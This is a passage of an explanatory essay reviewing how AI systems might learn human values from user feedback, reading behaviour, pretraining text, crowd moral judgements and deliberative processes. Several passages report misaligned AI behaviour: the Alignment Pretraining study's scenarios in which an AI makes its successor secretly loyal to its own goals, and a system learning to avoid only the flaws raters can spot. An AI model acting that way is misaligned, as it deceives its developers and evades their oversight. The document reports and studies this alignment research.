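| Mistral, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Complaints from a second collection of conversations, LMSYS, slightly improved one model's answers to the short questions but made both models' answers to the longer ones worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to look for unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

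Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user complaints are useful and that language-model judges fail to detect their value. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model insert an error, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked a stronger and a weaker model to improve the damaged answers, with or without simulated feedback explaining how to fix them. This feedback raised the stronger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the weaker model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. Even feedback that only reported a problem helped somewhat.

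The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The stronger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89%, and the weaker model's from 26% to 53%. For cases where only the revision written with feedback had dealt with the complaint, they showed both revisions to another language model without telling it the complaint. It preferred the successful revision in only 34% of the stronger model's cases and 54% of the weaker model's. It could also call a tie, so guessing would not necessarily score 50%. In the tests with inserted errors, revisions without feedback changed the style more often, which seemed to influence the judge.

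If this is right, Liu and colleagues' scores may underrate models that learned from complaints. The evidence is much stronger for the inserted errors than for the real complaints. A language model judged whether each revision solved the problem. When people checked a sample of its judgments, agreement was high for the inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but low for the real complaints (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that the drop on WildBench was misleading.

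Wang and colleagues did train models. They used each answer that a user had complained about as an example of what to avoid, and had the model write a new answer in response to the complaint as an example of what to prefer. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench from 48.7 to 51.7. Another method, which used answers that had satisfied users as the good examples, lowered it to 37.9. Complaints can evidently help on harder questions too, at least when a model learns what to avoid and doesn't simply imitate the replacements.

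This evidence is mostly about mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside about half of the real complaints because they applied only to the person who made them. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then mentioned that it should be vegan. The researchers might also have set aside a complaint that Answer B was too blunt. A developer could keep such complaints to personalise answers for the user who made them, as Jin and colleagues do by summarising each person's preferences from their past conversations. But deciding which complaints should change the chatbot for everybody is a value judgement that can't be made from the complaints alone.

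### Watching people read

Most users never comment on an answer, but they move their eyes and usually their mouse. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded these movements while 59 paid workers asked chatbots about topics of their own choice. They used a webcam to estimate where each worker was looking about ten times a second. In 695 cases, the workers saw two answers side by side and reported which they preferred.

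Reward models given only the text predicted these preferences with an accuracy of about 0.55, where guessing would give 0.50. A model that also used the mouse and eye data reached 0.64. Removing the mouse data reduced this to 0.61, and removing the eye data reduced it to 0.63. People tended to spend longer on answers they preferred and to read further into them. The mouse data was most useful for long answers, because people had to move the mouse to scroll.

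Accuracy from text alone was low. The chatbots' answers rarely contained obvious errors, so the workers' choices probably depended on things that weren't in the text, such as what each of them already knew. Reading behaviour reveals some of this context. But the workers were told to compare the answers and had to spend at least 90 seconds on the task, so they may have read more carefully than someone who just wants to know what to cook.

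Chang and colleagues also used each set of predictions to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10, and the average gain was 0.12 with the text-only predictions, 0.35 with the predictions that added mouse data, and 0.11 with the workers' own stated preferences. The training method used with the predictions gave more weight to confident ones, while the stated preferences came with no measure of confidence, so the results don't show that mouse data is a better guide to what workers prefer than their own statements.

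The researchers had to use those stated preferences to interpret the mouse movements. Without the preferences, a developer would know that somebody spent a minute on the paragraph about rent, but not whether they found it helpful. The method also can't score an answer that nobody has read yet, and it requires companies to track people closely. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could encourage tracking without consent.

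### When thanks are only polite

Kongsilp studied what happens when a small language model keeps learning from its users' reactions. Each simulated day, the model attempted 30 tasks, such as buying a product that matched a request, and a simulated user responded. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. He ran the simulation 127 times with different judges, and each run covered between two weeks and a year of simulated time.

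One kind of judge was a separate model that saw the request and the user's reaction but not the result. An early version, trained mostly on the WildReward data, scored "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A second version was trained on more varied examples, but it still scored polite resignation as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. If the user was silent, left without a word or merely settled for the result, the model being trained learned nothing from that attempt. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the runs trained on the true outcomes. They then declined, apparently because the training signals were reliable but too few, and by day 60 they were no better than a model that judged its own work.

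Even a judge that reads users' reactions perfectly would fail if the users don't know what happened. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database that the model was supposed to update. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Similarly, the café user may thank the chatbot warmly for Answer A and regret it when the rent doubles.

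Across 97 two-week runs, the model ended up worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (a correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp's results show that a developer needs to know how often real people thank a chatbot that has failed, which he couldn't measure because he scripted his users' politeness. They also show that thanks are most useful for tasks where users can check the result immediately, such as writing a formula.

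### Who gives feedback, and who is missing

According to Wang and colleagues, only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and those who do often have extreme opinions. The main problem is that users' decision to give feedback may depend on what they would say. The group's small share of users matters less, because 1% of a hundred million people is still a million.

Suppose a developer shows Answer A, which praises the café plan, to 1,000 users and Answer B to another 1,000. A pleases 600 users and B pleases 700. One in a hundred pleased users presses thumbs-up. Users who dislike A are bored, and one in a hundred of them presses thumbs-down. Users who dislike B feel insulted, and three in a hundred of them press thumbs-down. A then gets 6 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, while B gets 7 and 9. A looks better even though B pleased more users, and collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't help.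 To correct for this, the developer would have to find out what the silent users thought, for example by surveying a random sample of them.

Reading everyone's messages, instead of relying on feedback buttons, still gives a biased sample of opinions, because people have more reason to comment when something is wrong. About 12% of the conversations Wang and colleagues used contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction, but this doesn't mean that users were unhappy more often than happy. Praise is so rare that a few unusual users can account for most of it. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users, particularly in LMSYS, praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, to encourage it to continue.

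The public datasets also come from unusual groups. Many LMSYS users came to compare chatbots. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT's underlying models in exchange for sharing their conversations, so people unwilling to share are missing from nearly all the studies above. Companies' own data have a similar gap wherever users can opt out, as Anthropic's can. People who ask about an illness, a divorce or confidential work have more reason than most to do so. Developers can still learn from the messages of users who give no feedback, but they have no data from users who opt out. Overriding that choice would be wrong, so developers have to ask for volunteers, who may differ from the people who opted out.

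A wide range of users does help. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 people than with a similar amount from 10, and Peng and colleagues found that more users made a better reward model even with the same amount of data. But even if every user took part, the data would leave out people who are affected by an answer but aren't in the conversation. If the café fails, its staff lose their jobs and the user's family loses the savings. They might have wanted the chatbot to be much blunter than the user did.

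## The case for human writing as a record of values

Chat logs leave out the café's staff and the user's family, but many people in their position have written about it. Children whose parents lost the house have written memoirs, and waiters who turned up for work and found the door locked have posted on forums. A language model learns from writing like this in pretraining, before raters compare its answers or users give feedback.

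### More people than any panel

A model learns from text written by far more people than any developer could recruit, many of them long dead. The text includes laws, sermons, and letters to advice columns. Like older records of conduct, most of it is also free of chatbots' influence.

Human writing contains reasons as well as verdicts. A rating shows that someone preferred Answer B to Answer A, but a court explains in its judgment which facts mattered and often what would have changed the result. A novelist can follow a decision to its consequences twenty years later, which a rater can't do in a two-minute comparison.

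Writing can also show which choices were lapses, and this is hard to tell from conduct alone. People often write that they spent the evening on their phone and wish they had read a novel. Apologies are particularly informative because the writer describes an action and disowns it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since people can apologise without meaning it. But text already contains many explanations of why people act against their values, which an observer of conduct has to work out from scratch.

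### Why a good predictor might need to model values

Suppose a short story includes a letter from a café owner to her sister, who had read the lease but hadn't warned her about it. The letter begins, "You knew about the rent." To predict the rest well, a language model must have learned that people expect sisters to warn each other, and how people write to a sister who didn't.

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a general argument of this kind about systems trained to predict. He begins with the difficulty that predicting people well is not enough to make use of their values, because someone also has to be able to find those values in the system. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so their values would have to be in it somewhere, but nobody would know where to look.

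The same is true of a simulated forest and its trees. Yet researchers have found that neural networks trained to predict often contain something simple, such as a single neuron, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that no real network has room to track every leaf, so it has to use summaries, such as "tree", that keep only the information that matters at a distance. He calls these natural abstractions. He thinks "human" is one too, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so the summary should include them. He estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

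A model trained to predict text seems less likely to learn a single concept of human values than a single concept of trees, because people mostly agree on which things are trees. To predict text, the model has to keep track of what swindlers want, what their victims want, and what people pretend to want. It might do this very well with thousands of separate sets of values and no single concept of "human values".

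Even if the system contains a simple representation of human values, a developer still has to get the system to use it. Wentworth imagines further training on an imperfect record, such as ratings from people who often miss the rent clause. With a limited number of noisy ratings, the easiest way to predict them might be to use the model of human values that the system already has. With enough ratings, the system would learn that raters punish only the flaws they can spot in two minutes, and would aim to avoid only those. The ratings therefore have to be good enough to pick out human values, but not so plentiful or precise that the system learns the raters' habits instead. Wentworth says it may be impossible to meet both conditions. Assuming the simple representation exists, he gave this step a 10–20% chance of working and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term. In his account,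 text supplies the knowledge of values, but another source has to direct the system to it, and errors in that source still matter.

### Representing, reporting and acting

People who argue that language models have learned human values often conflate three claims. A model *represents* values if it contains what it would need to predict people's judgements. It *reports* them if it correctly answers questions about them, such as whether an adviser should mention the rent when discussing a client's plan. It *acts* on them if it mentions the rent when a user presents such a plan. The first two don't guarantee the third, since a con artist can understand his victims' values and describe them movingly without acting on them.

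Wentworth's argument concerns only representation, and it isn't an experiment. The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested inherited different leanings from the language models they were built on, which is some evidence that pretraining leaves traces of values. Surveys of models are evidence about the values they report. *Values in the Wild* (2025) comes closer to action, because it catalogues the values that Anthropic's Claude expresses in real conversations, and giving advice is a large part of what a chatbot does. Those values depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries", for instance, came up disproportionately often when people wanted relationship advice. But Anthropic had already trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the catalogue can't show which of these values came from pretraining text.

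### Teaching a model to report moral judgements

Delphi was an attempt to get from the first claim to the second. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, when *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) described its first version. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller account, published in a journal.

The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model with some extra training in common sense. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations that they assembled from four existing datasets. Most of the people who made the judgements were educated white crowdworkers in the United States. The approach follows a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's judgements about particular cases and look for the pattern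 behind them.

Delphi handled small changes of context well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples it had not seen in training, it matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3.

Jiang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that developers need to teach morality explicitly. Two of their other results suggest that the models had already learned much of it from text. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some worked examples, which didn't change the model. And Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000. A few examples can't contain much of morality, so they probably mainly showed the models what kind of answer the researchers wanted. If so, GPT-3's first score understated what the model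 had already learned. The comparison also favoured Delphi because it had trained on judgements from the same collection.

Visitors to Delphi's website soon found failures. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion, and people easily got it to make racist and pro-genocidal statements. The site added a disclaimer within days. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports the team's worry that Delphi might excuse running a red light because the driver was in a hurry. Delphi also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

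To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people and asked Delphi about all 8,094 combinations. Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people and others of low status. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned both that poor people are often denied their rights and that people think they shouldn't be, and the word "should" determined which of the two its answers reflected.

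*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that many of Delphi's judgements aren't moral. One of them, that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy, is medical advice. Another, that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues reply that psychologists have found no clear line between moral norms and other social ones, which addresses the coffee example better than the soy one.

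Delphi's developers mainly conclude that judgements collected from a crowd carry the crowd's prejudices, so a system also needs principles from elsewhere, as Rawls later argued. Training Delphi on corrected answers to 78,131 queries from the public reduced its error rate on rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Adding explicit rules such as "do not kill" raised its accuracy by 3.7 points on extreme cases but lowered it by 2 points on ordinary ones. The developers say that Delphi describes people's judgements without endorsing them and isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. To find its prejudices, they had to check 1.7 million judgements against a piece of writing, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they treated as ground truth.

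### Changing the text to change the behaviour

Evidence about action is harder to get, because a developer would have to train the same model on different text and compare what it does. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for one subject, writing about AI, in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might act treacherously when told it is an AI.

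The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text from which a filter had removed most writing about AI, about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by language models, such as invented news articles and stories. In one model's extra documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved well.

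The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Only some of the scenarios resembled those in the extra documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the extra documents | Other scenarios |
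|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% might partly reflect memorisation, since the researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of those scenarios. The drop from 40% to 6% is better evidence that the lesson generalised. The improvement also persisted after all four models were trained further on the same sample conversations and preference comparisons. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After this training, even the model trained on bad examples chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did, perhaps because those examples had made it better at distinguishing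 what to avoid.

But choosing between two written options is closer to describing behaviour than to acting. A model that completes the sentence "the AI would" with something honourable has not been tested in a situation where it could act otherwise. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured tendencies, that their models were too weak for realistic tests, and that they had the resources to train each version only once.

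The results also complicate the case for human writing. The best-behaved model learned its behaviour from documents that machines wrote to the researchers' specification, so its values came from the researchers, much as they come from the designers when raters follow a written guide. Human writing about AI made the models behave worse. Most of it did not record how anyone wanted AI to behave. People write about machines that turn on their makers because those stories are more interesting than stories about machines that do their jobs.

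### What people don't bother to write

People generally write more about the unusual than the ordinary, a tendency that researchers call *reporting bias*. In *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme counted words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "exhaled" 169,000 times, while "was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that newspapers mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

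People write more about broken norms than kept ones, which is partly an advantage for learning values. They write that somebody was late because they expect each other to be on time, so their complaints reveal the norm even while exaggerating how often people break it. Norms that nobody breaks are harder to learn. Few people have written, for example, that a bank clerk shouldn't read a customer's business plan aloud to the queue. Text probably also contains more betrayals and furious warnings than quiet conversations in which a friend mentions the rent and someone changes their plan, so a model could overestimate how blunt people usually are.

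Larger models may correct for some of this. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that large language models matched people's judgements of objects' typical colours considerably better than small ones did. Researchers can test this because they can ask people what colour a banana is. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) points out that an earlier study had taken its correct answers from Wikipedia, which has the same bias as the text it was supposed to check. For the same reason, a test of whether a model has learned people's values from text needs some record other than text.

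Text also records what people say, which may not be what they do. A traffic law contains the speed limit but not the higher speed that drivers may expect of one another. People who write obituaries or company mission statements have an audience to please, and people living under censorship leave out whatever could get them arrested. A reader who knows the circumstances can allow for this, and so can a model if other people wrote about those circumstances, as they often did after the censorship ended.

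### Who did the writing

Some people write far more than others, and many hardly write at all. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) cite a United Nations estimate that almost half the world had no internet access. They suspected that language models would therefore resemble people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries.

One study compared GPT's answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and trust. It used responses from 94,278 people in 65 countries and put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT 1,000 times each. For each country, it calculated how closely GPT's answers tracked the average person's, then compared this with a published measure of the country's cultural distance from the United States. Over the 49 countries with data, the correlation was −0.70, so GPT's answers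 tended to be less like those of people in countries that were culturally further from the United States. They were closest to the answers of people in the United States and Uruguay, and far from those of people in Ethiopia and Pakistan.

These are reports, but another of their tests bears on what the model represents. When they asked GPT how an average person would describe themselves, it mostly listed personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working. WEIRD people describe themselves this way, whereas people in much of the world more often mention their family and social roles. So GPT's picture of the average person also seemed skewed toward WEIRD people.

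The models in that study are now old, and all came from one American company. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires about morality to ten American and ten Chinese models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, although the Chinese government requires the country's models to promote socialist values. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, made only a slight difference. This suggests that something the developers share, such as the text they train on, matters more than their nationality. However, one of the questionnaires separates the two nationalities poorly. On it, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of other Chinese people, though the models leaned towards Americans much more strongly.

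Other recent tests found more variety. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in English and two forms of Chinese, and the answers varied more by language than by model. This is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' findings, since a model's answers can change with the language without getting much closer to what speakers of that language think. A developer then has to decide which language's answers reflect the model's values, if any do.

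Tunguz (2026) describes a test in which *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 leading models. Most gave answers that stressed individual self-expression, which fits the idea of a common source. But the models also differed widely. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave nearly identical answers, while a later DeepSeek model answered very differently from R1. Since developers train on much of the same web, differences this large between two models from one company probably come from the company's choices in selecting text or in later training.

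### Text that people didn't write

A growing share of text no longer records what any person thought. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive, collected between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers used programs that detect AI writing, and tested them on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI writing, to estimate how often they raised false alarms. After correcting for errors, the researchers estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

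The 24% includes pages whose authors only used a chatbot to tidy the grammar, and an apology edited this way is still the author's own. If the chatbot wrote the apology, the page mostly shows what a model predicts a sorry person would write. A developer who trains on that page learns about the older model and the values of whoever trained it.

Developers could respond by choosing their sources more carefully. Among the sites that other important sites link to most, such as those of Harvard and the European Union, only 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% among the least connected. But the least connected sites belong to small businesses, local clubs and private individuals, whose writing made text a broader record than any panel, so a developer who avoids them is left mostly with text from institutions. Ratings don't fully avoid the problem either, because some raters paste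 in a chatbot's answers. A developer could also train only on text from before 2022, but a model can learn little from that text, or from conduct of that time, about how a chatbot should behave.

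## The case that no existing record is the target

Someone who lost their savings on a café and wrote about it ten years later may understand the choice better than they did when they made it. They may also be bitter, or have forgotten how much they enjoyed the first year. Like the other records, their account reflects what one person happened to know and feel when they wrote it. Some philosophers and researchers conclude that an AI system should learn what people would judge if they knew the facts and had thought them through, which no record contains. Others doubt that such an answer exists, and think people have to create a standard themselves, by a process they can accept.

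### What people would want if they knew more

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every relevant fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved would feel, has no stake in the outcome and is otherwise a normal person. A contractor who rates the two answers to the café question has no stake but knows few of the facts, while the user knows more of them but has a large stake.

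In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested a similar target, *coherent extrapolated volition*, for a machine acting on behalf of all humanity. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) quotes his definition, which begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and adds the conditions that we were more like the people we want to be and had grown up further together. The machine would predict how everyone's wishes would change under these conditions and act on those that converged.

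Both theories explain how any of the records could be wrong. The rater who misses the rent clause gives a mistaken verdict because she would change it if she saw the clause. A system that aimed at informed judgement would also have had a reason to side with the abolitionists before they won, if slaveholders would have agreed with them after fully imagining a slave's life. That assumption is hopeful, because many slaveholders knew the facts well, so reflection would have had to change what they cared about.

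*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more modest version, in which a system tries to satisfy the preferences a person would have with better information. This works well for the rent clause. A developer could test it by showing the lease to half of the raters and comparing how many in each half prefer the frank answer.

But people's values also change in ways that have little to do with information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who practise an art to learn to appreciate it, and people who lower their hopes to fit what is available. Suppose the user would come to prize independence if they opened the café, and security if they kept the money. Either later self could know all the facts and be glad of the choice that led to it. An instruction to work out what the user would want on reflection gives no way to choose between them.

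It is also unclear how anyone could carry out the instruction. Klingefjord and his co-authors object that Yudkowsky's proposal treats people as black boxes whose behaviour a machine observes to simulate what they might want. If the machine predicted that we would all approve of some drastic plan after enough reflection, we would have no way to check.

A defender can reply that this confuses a standard with a method for meeting it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating an ideal agreement between people as the goal and proposing approximations as stand-in targets when time and computing power are limited. In the same way, a developer who can't simulate an ideal adviser could train a chatbot to mention any fact that would probably change the user's mind.

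This is a fair reply, and developers can act on it by collecting judgements from people with more facts, more time and less at stake. But they are then training on a stand-in for the ideal again, and need evidence that it is close. The only available evidence is more human judgement, also made under less than ideal conditions.

### Why there might be nothing fixed to find

One argument against a fixed set of values is that the right thing to do depends heavily on circumstances. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's hen night. Kindness is usually best in a quarrel, but sometimes people need to hear something blunt. For any value we list, we can probably think of a case where we would want someone to set it aside.

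This shows that a short list of values won't be enough, but there may still be something to find. The right dose of a drug depends on the patient's weight, age and kidney function, but each patient still has a right dose. A stronger argument would need a question that more detail could not settle.

In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms imagine that Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Alice says eating it would give her 1 unit of happiness, and Bob says it would give him 3.5. That doesn't show that Bob would enjoy it more, because his unit may be smaller than hers. A friend who listened to them both would have to compare them on her own scale, which they would have no reason to accept. Narens and Skyrms conclude that there is no correct answer to who should get the cookie. Whatever Alice and Bob settle on is a convention that could have been different.

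Narens and Skyrms also describe how the two might reach one. Each estimates how much the cookie matters to Alice compared with Bob. (More exactly, they compare the gap between Alice's best and worst outcomes with the gap between Bob's.) Suppose Alice's estimate is 2 and Bob's is 0.5. They take turns moving toward each other's estimate. Alice comes down to 1.5, Bob goes up to 0.8, Alice comes down to 1.2, and Bob goes up to meet her. They now agree that the cookie matters 1.2 times as much to Alice as to Bob, so she gets it. If she had lowered her estimate faster, they might have met at 0.8, and Bob would have got the cookie.

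The procedure lets them settle how much one person's happiness counts relative to another's, which no observer could have told them. But it favours whoever is more stubborn, and it counts only the people who take part, so two bank robbers could use it to agree on a robbery without considering the bank's customers.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) deals with a similar conflict within one person. If our values change over time, it isn't obvious which of them a decision should serve. Pettigrew treats the person's past, present and future selves as a group and takes a weighted average of what they want. He averages their beliefs separately, but we can ignore that step here by assuming all the selves agree about the café's prospects. The table gives invented scores for the user with the savings.

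| Self | Value of opening the café | Value of keeping the savings |
|---|---|---|
| Past self, who gave up holidays to save for it | 9 | 2 |
| Present self | 6 | 5 |
| Future self, who cares more about security | 2 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 5.67 | 5.33 |
| Average if the future self counts for half and the others for a quarter each | 4.75 | 6.25 |

The user should open the café if their selves get equal weight, and keep the money if the future self gets more. Pettigrew has no formula for the weights, but he says a past self should count for more if it made sacrifices for its goals, as this one did. He also gives a future self more weight if it will share many of the present self's beliefs, hopes and fears, so next week's self usually counts for more than the self ten years from now.

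That gives the user a sensible way to think about the decision, though sensible people could still choose different weights. The method also assumes that a 9 means the same to every self, which is the cookie problem again. And if the user were going to become cruel, the method would still give weight to their cruel future self.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, observes that people learn how to behave in most situations without having a complete set of rules. He wants AI systems to learn the same way, with no layer of instructions that counts as final. His proposal uses *quantilizers*, which reduce the risk of overoptimisation by picking at random from, say, the top 5% of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

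Demski applies this idea to choosing between AI systems. For a given task, such as advising people on business plans, the designers assemble several pools of systems they expect to behave acceptably. They write a scoring rule for each pool and keep only the systems that score best. In the next round, a system drawn at random from one pool proposes a new pool, and a system from another proposes a rule for scoring it. The best scorers form the next pool, and the rounds continue until they stop changing anything. If people's values change later, they can run more rounds.

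Each round is meant to improve on the last, because better systems do the judging. But a pool can stabilise without being any good. If the designers start with systems that flatter, those systems may approve of other flatterers in every round. The proposal is still a sketch, and its results would depend heavily on the designers' first rankings, which are another record of human judgement.

### Standards for a role

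Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the search for one set of preferences that a system should satisfy, but their alternative is closer to current practice. Like Leibo and colleagues, they think a system should meet the standards of the role it fills. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, developers already apply such standards more than they admit. When a rater says which answer is more helpful or less harmful, she is judging how well each answer meets a standard, not reporting what she wants for herself. A system can learn that standard from her ratings.

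A general chatbot's role is to be a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It gives more weight to the person's deeper values than to their immediate request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests.

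Answer A, which praises the café plan, fails this standard because the user can't make an informed decision without knowing that the rent will double. Answer B, which points out the flaw, meets the standard as long as it doesn't go on to tell the user what to do with their life. The standard doesn't specify how blunt the answer should be.

Somebody still has to decide what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate its standards, an approach they call *contractualist*. One reason they give for not just adding up everyone's preferences is that a majority can want something that wrongs a minority. In their example, most users would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders have a good claim to a veto. Another reason is that people who would never agree on how to rank all outcomes can often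 agree on a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any company would build a machine that served all of humanity impartially, because companies have to satisfy investors and obey governments.

It is harder to say what makes an agreement fair. On one view, it is enough that everyone gains compared with a fair starting point. On another, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, developers must be able to justify the standard to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The two views might differ about the user's landlord, who is better off if chatbots don't mention rent clauses. On the first view, he could negotiate for something in return for accepting that they do. On Scanlon's view he gets nothing, because wanting a tenant to stay ignorant isn't a reasonable objection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards Scanlon's view.

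They also accept that people won't always agree. If a system hardly affects anyone but its user, they see little harm in letting people use systems that follow different standards. In other cases, they suggest using the standards that people would agree to if they negotiated. This is practical, since nobody can hold a negotiation about every prompt. But nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement, so this part of their proposal has the same difficulty as Yudkowsky's.

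### Interviewing 500 Americans about wisdom

Klingefjord and his co-authors built a working procedure designed to avoid the vague statements that people often approve when they vote on how AI should behave, such as that it "should be fun". Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as something a person looks for when making a choice, and not merely as a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you need one that is open, but only your wish for somewhere you can talk intimately reflects your values.

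The study's 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that somebody might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion who asked what she should do, another from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good reply should pay attention to. If the participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what had mattered to them at the time. It wrote up the result as a card, which the participant could edit, and 97% of participants ended up with one.

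Participants next compared the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone who had lived by one value came to live by another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that many other arrows point to.

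PageRank can give more influence to values held by people with relevant experience, even though nobody has labelled them as experts. In the 60 conversations where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". This value rose in the PageRank order as more participants' judgements came in, whereas it would have slipped slightly under a simple vote count.

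About 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought their own value had a fair place in the graph, even if others had judged another value wiser. Only one small group of arrows formed a circle, with each value judged wiser than the one before. These results are encouraging for such divisive questions, and they are close to the most important evidence for anyone who thinks a standard gets its authority from people's acceptance.

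It is weaker evidence that the winning values are wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a well-told story. Klingefjord and his co-authors acknowledge this risk. They also report that participants were as likely to approve a card written for a different question (38.3%) as one written for their own (38.2%), and take this to mean that the values apply widely. It could also mean that some cards are too general to guide a reply to any particular question. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published it, and they note that the best values for a person giving advice may not be the best ones for a chatbot.

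### How OpenAI asked the public

OpenAI supported the moral graph through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. OpenAI says its Collective Alignment team later grew out of that programme. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the team describes asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries how chatbots should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices.

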